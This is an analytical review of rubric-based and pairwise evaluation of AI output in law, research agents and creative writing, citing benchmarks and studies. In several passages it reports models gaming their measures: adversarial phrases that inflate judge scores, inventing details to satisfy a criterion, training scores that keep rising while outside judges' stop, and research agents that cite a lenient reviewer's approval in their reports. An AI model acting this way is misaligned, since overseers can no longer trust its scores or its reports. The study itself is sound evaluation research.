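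Style can also reveal which model wrote an answer. Patwardhan and colleagues removed model names from the files, but OpenAI's models used many em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok sometimes mentioned its own name. On a crowd-voted leaderboard such as Chatbot Arena, such habits could let voters favour a company they like.

Crowd voters also usually lack the time or knowledge to check an answer, so they can mistake a confident tone for accuracy. In one early test, GPT-4's choices agreed with those of ordinary users more than 80% of the time. The professionals in GDPval agreed with one another less often, but the measures differ, and people may agree more easily about a pleasant answer than about a correct one. Lee and colleagues' experiment with expressions of doubt showed that tone can sway model judges too.

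Comparisons seem harder to manipulate in one respect. Nagl cites evidence that adversarial phrases, words added to an answer to raise its score, work less well on judges that compare two answers than on judges that score answers one at a time.

### The winner may still be bad

A Bradley-Terry ranking has no absolute standard. Adding the same number to every strength multiplies the top and bottom of the formula's fraction equally, so no probability changes. If all three letters of condolence mentioned the dead person's debts, readers could still choose between them 10 to 5 and 12 to 3, and the strengths would be the same as before. Similarly, comparing two replies to "My baby has a fever" would produce a winner even if both left out the emergency advice, while a rubric whose one criterion required that advice would fail both.

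Evaluators can anchor the scale by including work of known quality. GDPval uses the professional's own work, so a model that wins half of its comparisons is about as good as the professional. What that score means depends on how good the professional's work is, and Brand and Burnham add that some of it may leave little room for improvement. They also note that little is known about whether the graders judged as a paying customer would or went by superficial features.

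Choosing the better of two answers also gives no reasons for the choice. A developer who learns that a model lost 60% of its comparisons doesn't know what to fix, and a patient can't tell which part of a reply was unsafe. Nagl considers this a decisive objection to using comparisons in exams, because German law entitles candidates to the main reasons for their grade. A script's result would also depend on the other candidates, so the same script could pass one year and fail the next. Nagl concludes that comparisons suit leaderboards better than exams.

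The number of pairs also grows quickly. Ranking 20 answers takes 20 rubric scores, but those answers form 190 pairs. At the lawyers' median speeds, comparing every pair is faster than rubric scoring only for five or fewer answers. But evaluators can compare just a sample of pairs and combine the results with the Bradley-Terry model. They also don't have to write a rubric. For one Chinese legal benchmark, writing each task and its rubric took about three expert hours.

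### Writing criteria from comparisons

An evaluator can ask judges to choose the better answer first and explain why afterwards. GDPval's professionals justified their choices in writing, and Patwardhan and colleagues grouped the reasons. The most common reason Claude, Gemini and Grok lost was failure to follow instructions, while GPT-5 lost mainly because of its formatting. Each group of reasons could become a criterion, based on faults that affected experts' choices rather than on what a rubric's author expected to matter.

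*Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) does something similar with models during training. While Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was trained with GRPO, o3-mini made eight comparisons and drew new criteria from them. The trained model scored higher than versions trained on fixed rubrics written by people or on a judge's overall rating. The final test did not use the new criteria, so the model could not earn points simply by meeting them. But the test still scored answers against a rubric, and rubric scores can rise while whole answers get worse.

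Comparisons can also train a scorer that works on one text at a time. Licht and colleagues fine-tuned small models on pairs that people had judged, and as few as 1,000 pairs were enough to match or beat much larger models that had only received instructions. Such a scorer takes little compute to run. It learns whatever shaped the human choices, including qualities that nobody named, but also any preference for length or polish. Its scores are no easier to explain than the choices were.

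When a reader turns a preference between two answers into a rubric criterion, the criterion can leave out the quality that decided the preference. A reader may prefer one letter of condolence because it sounds as if the writer knew the dead person. If asked for a criterion, the reader might write "mentions a specific memory", which a judge can check but a model can satisfy by inventing a memory. Yang and colleagues suggest that the person comparing answers use the rubric as a guide instead of a scoring sheet. Nagl proposes comparing answers with fixed examples and giving a reason for each criterion, but found no test of this method on legal answers.

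## Do rubric scores for research work track its value?

A lawyer can compare two memos in minutes because the client has already asked the question. In research, choosing the question is part of the work, and it may take years to learn whether the choice was good. Evaluators have mostly graded narrower tasks where someone else chose the question, such as repeating a finished study, writing a report with citations or proposing a plan.

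### Repeating a finished study

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) tested whether AI agents could reproduce the results of 20 papers that a major machine-learning conference had highlighted in 2024. The agents had to write the code themselves, without seeing the original code or the rubric. Software then ran their code on a fresh machine, so that graders could tell real results from numbers an agent had copied into its files.

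Each rubric is a tree. The top level states that the agent has reproduced the paper's core contributions, and the branches divide this into separate contributions and experiments. Each branch ends in pass-or-fail criteria that an expert could check in under 15 minutes. A branch's score is the weighted average of the scores below it. One of the paper's authors helped write each rubric, which took several weeks. The 20 rubrics contain 8,316 criteria in total.

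In a nested rubric, a contribution that carries half of a paper's weight keeps that half whether it is split into 5 criteria or 500, unlike in a flat list.

For each criterion, the judge checks whether the code looks correct, whether it ran, or whether its output agrees with the paper. If an experiment has one criterion of each type, equally weighted, an agent that writes and runs the code but gets the opposite result from the paper still earns two thirds of the points. Starace and colleagues gave this partial credit so that scores would rise gradually as agents improved, though they note that the result criteria alone would define a replication.

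A version of the benchmark that grades only whether the code looks correct, without running it, cuts the cost of grading by about 85%. But for OpenAI's o1, its scores had a correlation of only 0.48 with scores on the full benchmark, so the part that was easiest to grade was a poor guide to whether the replication worked.

Starace and colleagues tested their model judge on attempts at five papers, having marked the attempts by hand. OpenAI's o3-mini reached an F1 of 0.83, compared with 0.49 for random marks, and cost about $66 per attempt. The larger o1 reached 0.84 for $830. The researchers say the judge is still less accurate than an expert, but an expert can need tens of hours to grade one attempt.

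PaperBench measures engineering well, and because its rubric is hidden, an agent has to work out which results matter. None of its criteria assess whether the study was worth doing or whether its conclusions follow from its experiments, because the paper being replicated supplies the question, the hypothesis and the argument.

### Writing a report from other people's work

*ResearchQA* (2025) contains 21,400 questions in 75 academic fields. GPT-4.1 mini wrote the questions and rubrics from articles that survey published research, and did some of the filtering. According to *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a question has about 7.5 criteria on average, which cover facts, comparisons, depth of discussion and references to particular works. The score is the share of criteria met, so one criterion is worth about 13 points out of 100.

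These rubrics mainly test whether an answer covers what a survey covered, which is reasonable for a literature summary. But a report showing that the surveyed studies share a flaw would probably earn no credit for it unless the survey had made the same point. Only 362 of the questions come from the humanities, where the argument is often most of the work, while 7,500 come from health and medicine.

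The judge may be the same model that wrote the criteria. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), which proposes a way to train research agents, ran ResearchQA's official evaluation with GPT-4.1 mini as the judge. An error the model made in writing a criterion could then go uncorrected in the marking.

*ResearchRubrics* (2025), from the data company Scale AI, instead uses more than 2,500 criteria written by human experts. The whole benchmark took over 2,800 hours of human labour. The criteria cover sound reasoning and clarity as well as factual support. Leading systems, including Google's and OpenAI's research agents, met under 68% of the criteria on average. They lost points mostly by missing context that the request implied but didn't state, and by reasoning poorly about what they found.

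Experts can therefore write criteria that go beyond coverage. But a criterion about reasoning usually has to name the inference a good report should draw, so a report gets credit for reaching an insight the expert already had and not for reaching a better one.

*LifeSearch* compared rubric scores with readers' rankings of 210 anonymous reports, which seven systems had written for 30 tasks. The human and rubric rankings had a correlation of 0.89 and put the same four systems on top. This is weaker evidence than the number of reports suggests, because correlating the two final rankings of the seven systems, which differ only in the order of the last three, gives exactly the same figure. The result shows that the rubrics and the readers largely agreed about the systems, but not that a rubric score can pick the better of two reports on the same question. The readers also ranked the reports by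 accuracy, completeness and formatting, which a rubric can list fairly easily.

*Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) collected broader judgments from readers. Its 16 experts compared pairs of reports and chose the one they preferred overall, considering usefulness and coherence as well as completeness. At least three experts judged each pair, and the researchers trained a rubric-writing system on the majority verdicts, which could bring usefulness into the criteria. But the experts judged usefulness by reading, and neither study followed someone who used a report to make a decision or design an experiment.

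### Proposing a research plan

Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) trained a model on rubric scores in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, then asked experts whether its research plans had improved. Llama 4 Maverick turned each published paper into up to three research goals describing the problem the paper's authors had faced, and wrote 15 criteria and a reference plan for each goal. Claude Sonnet 4 cut the criteria to 10 and kept the best goal from each paper, which gave 6,872 training goals in machine learning.

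One goal is to find a way to improve the instructions that language models read before using software tools. Some of its criteria repeat the stated requirements, such as full automation. Others cover things that aren't in the goal, such as a rule for when to stop revising the instructions.

The grader was a copy of the untrained model, Qwen3-30B. It counted a criterion as met only if the relevant part of the plan also followed seven general guidelines. Among other things, that part had to be specific and well justified, with no overlooked flaws or needless cost. Each criterion therefore included a test of soundness, which a plain checklist lacks. The reward was

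reward = (criteria met ÷ all criteria) − 1 if the plan is over 750 words or in the wrong format

Goel and colleagues trained versions of a smaller model to check whether both sets of requirements were needed. Three model judges preferred plans from the version trained on both sets in 63% of comparisons with the version trained only on the general guidelines, and in 69% with the version trained only on the specific criteria.

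Twenty-five machine-learning experts compared plans from the 30B model before and after training. Three experts judged each of 100 goals and had 45 minutes per comparison. All three agreed on 33 goals, and they preferred the trained model's plan on 31 of those. The average score rose from 7.31 to 7.89 out of 10.

| What the experts compared | Trained model's plan preferred |
|---|---|
| Meets the requirements of the goal | 77.1% |
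| Would lead to better research outcomes | 73.4% |
| Investigates the question more soundly | 72.5% |
| Overall usefulness to a graduate student | 70.0% |
| Makes clear what to do | 43.7% |
| Is feasible, without needless complexity | 36.4% |

This is the best evidence so far that training on rubrics can produce gains that people recognise. Model judges had not settled the question in science, where two of them disagreed almost completely about the trained answers in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*. However, the experts' lower ratings for clarity and feasibility resemble the side effects of rubric-based training in medicine.

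The main difference may be that Goel and colleagues took precautions. They added the word limit after early versions of the training made plans much longer. They also used the model from training step 100, because after about step 120 the training grader's scores kept rising while scores from Claude Sonnet 4, which was not used in training, stopped rising with them. Later plans contained more unnecessary detail. The experts judged only one trained version, so the study can't show which of the word limit, the early stop and the guidelines mattered most.

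The experts also judged plans that nobody carried out. Every goal came from a published paper, so conference reviewers had already accepted the question as worthwhile. Goel and colleagues deliberately leave judgments of novelty and value to the human researcher who sets the goal. Their rubrics test whether a plan addresses a good question, and some criteria reflect the approach the source paper happened to take.

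### Could model judges have replaced the experts?

The table shows how often each judge chose the same plan as the majority of the experts.

| Judge | Agreement with the experts | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 75.3% | 0.44 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.9% | 0.27 |
| Majority of the three models | 69.2% | 0.30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 50.0% | 0.08 |

Only GPT-5 agreed with the experts much more than chance would predict, though it and Gemini look about equally good before correcting for chance. The experts preferred the trained model's plan 70% of the time, so a judge that always chose that plan would agree with them about 70% of the time. On the full test set, Gemini chose it in 80% of pairs and GPT-5 in 62%. Working back from the kappa formula, we get a chance agreement of about 64% for Gemini and 56% for GPT-5. GPT-5's kappa of 0.44 is still below the kappa of about 0.6 that judges reached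 on single criteria in PRBench.

Agreement on single criteria was even worse, with a kappa of at most 0.25. The models agreed with 89% to 98% of the experts' "not met" marks but only 22% to 49% of their "met" marks. The experts usually marked a criterion as met if the plan addressed it, even imperfectly, while the models looked for flaws. The models' scores could still rise when the plans improved, but the experts would have given the same plan a much higher score.

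Goel and colleagues also trained models on medical papers and on preprints from eight subjects. They had only model judges for these, so the evidence of human approval covers only machine learning. Rubric scores rose there as well, but when the judges compared whole medical plans, Claude Sonnet 4 chose the trained model's plan in 28.5% of pairs, GPT-5 in 60.7% and Gemini in 69.1%.

### When the agent has to do the research

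An expert who reviews a research plan judges it before any experiment has failed. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested what agents do afterwards. They gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers and asked the papers' authors to review the agents' results as conference submissions. One question was whether changes to a language model's weights can control its personality traits. The other was how to detect that new data have made a model for tabular data unreliable before the correct answers are known.

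The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use and rented graphics processors. They did the engineering almost without help, repairing crashed machines and running hundreds of experiments, and produced complete papers. On a scale from 1 to 6, the authors gave the personality paper a 2 and the data paper a 1, both clear rejections.

These agents could do much of what PaperBench grades, but failed at the parts of research that a finished paper would have supplied. They might also have scored well on a rubric for plans, because the authors found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas. But then the agents tested those hypotheses on small, hand-made or synthetic datasets, dropped them after weak results and settled for narrower claims. The agent working on personality had planned to spend 36 to 48 hours exploring three methods, but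 settled on one after five hours. Both agents stopped with more than half of their model budget unspent.

### Which objections could a rubric have stated beforehand?

The table lists the authors' main objections and considers whether an expert could have turned each into a criterion before seeing the papers.

| Objection | Paper | Could a rubric have stated it? |
|---|---|---|
| No figures showing results | Personality | Yes, and almost any judge could check it |
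| Rebuilt a rival method instead of using its public code | Data | Yes, if the rubric's author knows the rival methods |
| Too few tests on real data that had changed naturally | Data | Yes, an expert in the field would expect them |
| No principle behind the choice of five traits | Personality | Yes, but the judge must decide whether a justification is good |
| Trained on words typical of a trait, then measured the trait by counting such words | Personality | Only as a general rule against circular measures |
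| Concluded from a few failures that no method of this kind could work | Data | Only as a general rule that claims must fit the evidence |
| Recommended a detector that repeats earlier work | Data | Partly, by listing the best-known earlier work |
| Unclear what problem the approach solves | Personality | Only by asking whether the work matters |

Specific criteria could have covered about half of these objections. Catching the more damaging ones requires a broad criterion and a judge who can apply it to an unforeseen mistake. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the data paper, compared its sweeping negative conclusion to a "proof by example" and said it undid one of the paper's main contributions. A rubric's author could hardly have listed that conclusion in advance, since the agent reached it only after its first attempts failed.

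Model judges noticed some of these faults. Each agent could send its draft to a separate copy of the model, which saw nothing else. That reviewer objected to the hand-picked traits and pointed out that six failed statistics don't prove a general negative. It never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision. But it listed the serious flaws among many minor ones, and the agents treated them all as about equally important. They added caveats instead of redesigning the experiments. David Africa, who reviewed the personality paper, then criticised its dense and heavily hedged prose.

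This resembles the problem with additive scoring, where one decisive fault can be hidden among small ones. Even so, we can't conclude that the model reviewer recognises good research, because both papers were poor and, as Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge, a reviewer that rejects everything would have given the same verdicts. One of the outside AI reviewing tools was far more lenient. It recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents cited its approval in their final reports.

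Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI system had written them. The reviewers had also spent months answering the same questions in their own way, and one of them, Africa, remarked outside his formal review that the agent had missed the point of his group's paper. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of them are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. They repeated the data experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software and saw many of the same failures, though this agent did find real data that had changed naturally.

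Blind reviewers wouldn't necessarily be a better standard. When two committees at NeurIPS, the conference both original papers were written for, reviewed the same submissions, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. About half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if reviewed again. That kind of noise probably doesn't explain scores as low as 1 and 2 from reviewers who know the question well.

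Earlier work had found that training a model on a narrow set of harmful answers can make it misbehave much more widely. In the personality paper, the agent also found that training on the style of such answers alone did not have this effect. Africa called this significant because it went against what he expected. A rubric based on his group's own paper would probably have had no criterion for it.

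## Do rubric scores for writing track good writing?

Researchers can test a paper's claims by repeating its experiments, but someone has to read a story to find out whether it is good. Reading takes time, and schools were looking for a faster way to mark essays long before language models existed.

### Automatic marks for school essays

Software for marking essays first appeared in 1966, and a later example is e-rater, from the American Educational Testing Service (ETS). Les Perelman, a retired MIT professor, argues in *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater* (2020) that such systems count features that stand in for good writing, so a student can earn a high mark by inserting those features into any text. To demonstrate this, Perelman's BABEL Generator produces grammatical nonsense. Engadget (2014) quotes one of its sentences, "Privateness has not been and undoubtedly never will be lauded, precarious,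 and decent", and reports that its essays could score 90% or better. According to the National Education Policy Center, e-rater also rewards length, so for later tests Perelman shuffled two short nonsense essays into one longer one.

Defenders of essay-scoring software first answered that its marks closely matched those of human graders. Perelman replies in *Construct Validity, Length, Score, and Time in Holistically Graded Writing Assessments* that this was not enough. Most students who write long essays with unusual words probably write fairly well, so counting words can match a grader's marks until students start writing to raise the count.

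ETS researchers Cahill, Chodorow and Flor (2018) found in *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays* that software could flag nonsense essays generated by BABEL without harming a large set of good-faith essays. Perelman objected that students could not use the generator because it was a research tool. Cahill and colleagues accept that nonsense is only one way to game a score and recommend that developers widen the range of writing skills their systems measure.

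A current language model would probably recognise BABEL's sentences as nonsense, but it is less clear whether the model can tell good prose from prose that is merely fluent and complete.

### How current writing benchmarks work

*WritingBench* (Wu, Mei and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,239 writing tasks, from legal opinions and marketing copy to fiction. Language models drafted the tasks, and people revised them and added source material. For each task, a model writes five criteria and describes what different scores on each one mean. A judge scores the answer from 1 to 10 on every criterion, and the final score is the average. To make judging cheaper, Wu and colleagues trained a small model to do it.

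They tested the method on 300 tasks. Five annotators with a background in linguistics chose the better of two answers or called them equal. With criteria written for each task, ChatGPT-4o agreed with the annotators 79% of the time and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 87%. The figures were 69% and 65% with a single list of criteria for all tasks, and 40% and 59% with lists that experts had written for each field. The small judge agreed with the annotators 83% of the time.

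Criteria that fit the task therefore seem to help considerably. But only about a fifth of the benchmark's tasks are in literature and art, and the annotators were not professional writers. The paired answers also came from different models, whose average benchmark scores ranged from 5.0 to 8.6, so many pairs may have been easy to tell apart. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that subjective preferences matter more when both answers are fairly good.

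Training results give another reason for caution about these scores. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, on 12,000 writing samples that their judge had selected. Its score rose from 6.35 to 8.49, above ChatGPT-4o (8.16) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (7.71). Training on all 24,000 samples, including those the judge had rejected, gave 8.45, so the judge's selection made little difference to the score. In *R2-Write* (April 2026), Liu, Zhang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model to criticise and revise its drafts. Its WritingBench score rose from 71.8 to 83.8 out of 100, above Gemini 2.5 Pro (82.2).

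It seems more likely that the benchmark rewards habits a small model can learn quickly, such as covering everything in the brief, than that these small models learned to write better than much stronger ones. The scores for individual requirements fit this explanation. On tasks that specify a format, ChatGPT-4o scored 8.9 on the format criteria and 8.2 overall. Wu and colleagues note that the remaining criteria mostly concern content, such as depth and the use of sources.

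*LLM Review* (2026) uses GPT-4o to score science-fiction stories from 0 to 5 on five qualities, such as character depth and world-building. It averages three rounds of scoring for each story, which reduces random variation but not any consistent bias. *LongWriter-Zero* (2025) uses pairwise comparison instead. Its Arena-Write test compares a model's answers to 100 instructions with those of six other models, and a separate test on 200 user requests uses both GPT-4.1 and human judges.

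### Expert writers and model judges on the same stories

Chakrabarty, Laban and colleagues (2023), in *Art or Artifice?*, asked eight creative-writing teachers, students and authors how they would measure creativity in fiction. The researchers turned their 126 suggestions into 14 yes-or-no tests, such as whether the ending feels earned and whether the story has a subtext.

They then collected 12 stories from *The New Yorker* and had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 1.3 each write a story from a one-sentence summary of each plot. The models expanded their stories until each was within 200 words of the original, so length could not decide the result. Ten other experts, including literary agents and professors, read the stories without being told who wrote them. Three experts applied all 14 tests to each story, which produced 2,016 verdicts with written reasons.

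The *New Yorker* stories passed 84.7% of the tests, while Claude's passed 30.0%, GPT-4's 27.9% and GPT-3.5's 8.7%. The experts agreed moderately on single tests (average kappa 0.41) and more closely on how many tests a story passed (correlation 0.69), so an expert's total for a story is more reliable than any single verdict.

When the same three models applied the tests to the stories, their average agreement with the experts' majority verdict was close to zero. The table shows some of the tests.

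| Test | Agreement among experts (kappa) | GPT-4's agreement with the experts (kappa) |
|---|---|---|
| The parts form a coherent whole | 0.27 | −0.01 |
| The pacing is balanced | 0.39 | 0.00 |
| The ending feels earned | 0.48 | 0.02 |
| The turns are surprising and appropriate | 0.39 | 0.00 |
| The story presents diverse perspectives convincingly | 0.44 | 0.26 |
| The story avoids clichés | 0.40 | 0.31 |
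| The theme is original | 0.66 | −0.01 |
| The story has a subtext | 0.66 | 0.00 |
| Average of all 14 tests | 0.41 | 0.04 |

The prompts may explain part of the failure. GPT-4's kappa was 0.00 on the test of whether a fictional world is believable. For that test, the models first had to list details that appeal to each of the five senses. Almost any story has a few, so a model could find them and answer yes, while an expert would ask whether the details made the place feel real.

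The experts' reasons also show how a criterion that only checks whether a feature is present could reward bad prose. One test asks whether a story uses metaphor, idiom or allusion in a sophisticated way. Stories that passed tended to use them sparingly, while those that failed often had overwrought or meaningless ones. A judge that counted metaphors could easily favor the stories that failed. One expert remarked that the AI "clearly knows the different elements of a story" but can't combine them into a satisfying narrative.

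These models are now very old, and there were only 48 stories. Later work has found only somewhat better agreement. *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation* (2025) had a model judge rate plots for logic and originality, and counted a plot as creative if it scored at least 4 on both. Only 3 of the 150 plots that people considered creative met this standard, and none of the other 150 did. A lower threshold would have caught more of the creative plots, so this mainly shows that the judge's originality scores were far too low.

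*The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (August 2026) compared model and human scores for human-written stories on 11 qualities. The scores were weakly correlated on seven of them. For creativity, Kendall's tau was 0.23. The model could, to some extent, recognise stories with a lot of structural detail, but its scores for surprise did not reliably predict how people would rate the same story.

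### Which readers should the score match?

Expert taste is only one possible standard for writing. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) collected 10,920 pairwise judgments from 28 readers with graduate training in creative writing and 516 college-educated general readers. In one condition, the trained readers favoured human excerpts over AI ones for writing quality by odds of roughly eight to one, while the general readers favoured the AI excerpts. The paper's title refers to a different condition, in which the models had been trained on authors' books.

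The trained readers agreed with one another on writing quality far more than the general readers did (kappa of 0.41 versus 0.08). The general readers agreed so little that any judge's agreement with them individually would also be low. A judge could still predict which text most of them would choose, but it would then often contradict the trained readers.

Including non-experts as raters may also change how AI stories compare with human ones. *Measuring Psychological Depth in Language Models* (2024) used non-expert raters and reached a more favourable view of AI stories than Chakrabarty, Laban and colleagues did. Its researchers think this may also be because they gave the models premises more complex than a single sentence.

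A developer who reports one score for "writing quality" has therefore chosen a readership, perhaps without noticing. Model-written criteria make the choice harder to see, because nobody states whose taste they represent. It is also unclear whose taste is behind the earlier finding that rubric-based training improved a model's writing, since that finding rests on the preferences of two model judges.

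### Evidence in favour of model judges

Other studies are more favourable to model judges. *When Reasoning Supervision Hurts* (2026) reviews several, including a 2023 experiment in which models given the same instructions as human raters gave ratings that tracked those of experts. In another study, GPT-4's scores for summaries correlated at 0.514 with human scores. That correlation is moderate, and summaries are easier to judge because they can be compared with the original text.

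Liu and colleagues checked their rubrics more directly. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had written two rubrics for each task, one listing the information the answer should contain and one covering general qualities such as fluency and creativity. The researchers had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.1 score answers to 100 tasks, half creative writing and half reports. Three human experts then reviewed the scores and the judges' reasons. They accepted 90.3% of the evaluations overall, 89.3% for creative writing and 91.3% for reports.

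This shows that the judges' scores were rarely absurd. But an expert who has already seen a score and a fluent justification has to find a reason to reject it, and may well accept a 7 for a story they would have given a 6. In a blind test, the experts would score the stories first, and the researchers would then compare those scores with the judges'.

The experts could accept all of a judge's scores even if the judge couldn't tell the best story from the worst. If they would score all 50 creative answers between 6 and 8, and accept anything within a point of their own score, they would accept a 7 for every answer. The real scores may have been this close together, because one model wrote all the answers and the judges' average scores for general quality were between 7.05 and 7.35 out of 10. Liu and colleagues could have tested for this by including some deliberately wrong scores and checking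 whether the experts rejected them.

Liu and colleagues also take the similar averages as a sign that the judges are reliable, but two judges can have the same average and still disagree about every story. Even real agreement between models may reflect a shared bias. In *LitReview Arena* (2026), a test of AI-written literature reviews, two model judges agreed with each other more than 70% of the time on every quality they judged, including those on which they agreed poorly with experts. The researchers suspect that both models gave too much weight to polish.

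### Which qualities can a criterion describe?

The expert verdicts in *Art or Artifice?* don't support the view that a rubric can describe structure and fit to the brief but not voice, surprise or subtext. The experts turned all these qualities into questions, and they agreed more about subtext (0.66) than about coherence (0.27). This is partly because almost none of the AI stories had a subtext while most of the *New Yorker* stories did, which made the verdicts easy. GPT-4 also judged coherence and pacing no better than subtext, so in 2023 model judges were not weak only on the subtler qualities.

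Spangher, Ho and colleagues tested the division on a much larger scale in *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (October 2026). They took 1,270 criteria from eight fields, including humour, creative writing and peer review, and tested whether one model could convey each criterion to another in words. A first model labels a set of texts by the criterion, such as whether a joke ends with a surprise. A second model sees only the labelled texts and writes down the rule it infers from them. The first model then applies that rule to new texts, and the researchers measure how well the new labels match those from the original criterion.

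They repeated this with 14 models of different sizes and estimated how the results would change as models improved.

| Result | Criteria | Typical examples |
|---|---|---|
| Models can already convey it | 321 | The mechanics of a setup and punchline |
| Improving with more capable models | 884 | Whether a story's world is coherent |
| Levels off below the standard for simple rules | 65 | Comic voice, a community's in-jokes |

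The results for structure and voice are roughly what we would expect. The criteria that level off mostly depend on who wrote a text and for whom, which a reader can't learn from the text alone. Even GPT-5.6, which is far more capable than the 14 models, fell below the standard on all 65. Giving the models examples along with the definition barely helped.

Surprise doesn't fit the expected division. Models can convey to one another whether a joke ends with a surprise, but their scores for surprise in stories didn't follow people's scores. Both findings can be true because Spangher and colleagues measured whether models understand one another and used no human labels. Two models can apply the same clear rule for surprise even if a human reader would reject it.

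Human agreement follows a different pattern. Spangher and colleagues found earlier studies of human agreement for 37 of the 65 criteria that level off, and people agreed at least moderately on 28 of those 37. For example, trained coders consistently identified parody in television scenes. Earlier studies also covered 679 of the criteria that models could convey or were learning to convey, and people agreed poorly on 53% of these, including how much a joke makes people laugh. These comparisons are rough because the earlier studies used different texts and definitions. The classification of any single criterion is also uncertain, though the overall proportions held up when the researchers resampled the data.

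Even so, the mismatch is another reason not to follow *FinResearchBench II* in keeping only the criteria on which models agree. Readers of a letter of condolence might readily agree that a joke about the dead person is affectionate because they know how the family talks. A criterion such as "any humour suits the family" is easy to write, but a judge would need that knowledge to apply it.

Another option is to learn from writers' choices without naming the qualities behind them. *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (2025) trained models on edits to text, taking each edit as a sign of what the editor preferred. Its scorer was 74% accurate on the paper's own benchmark of writing quality, well ahead of existing methods, and the researchers also checked it with nine professional writers. The scorer helped remove some of the mannerisms of AI prose, but the researchers say the results still fall far short of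 expert writing.
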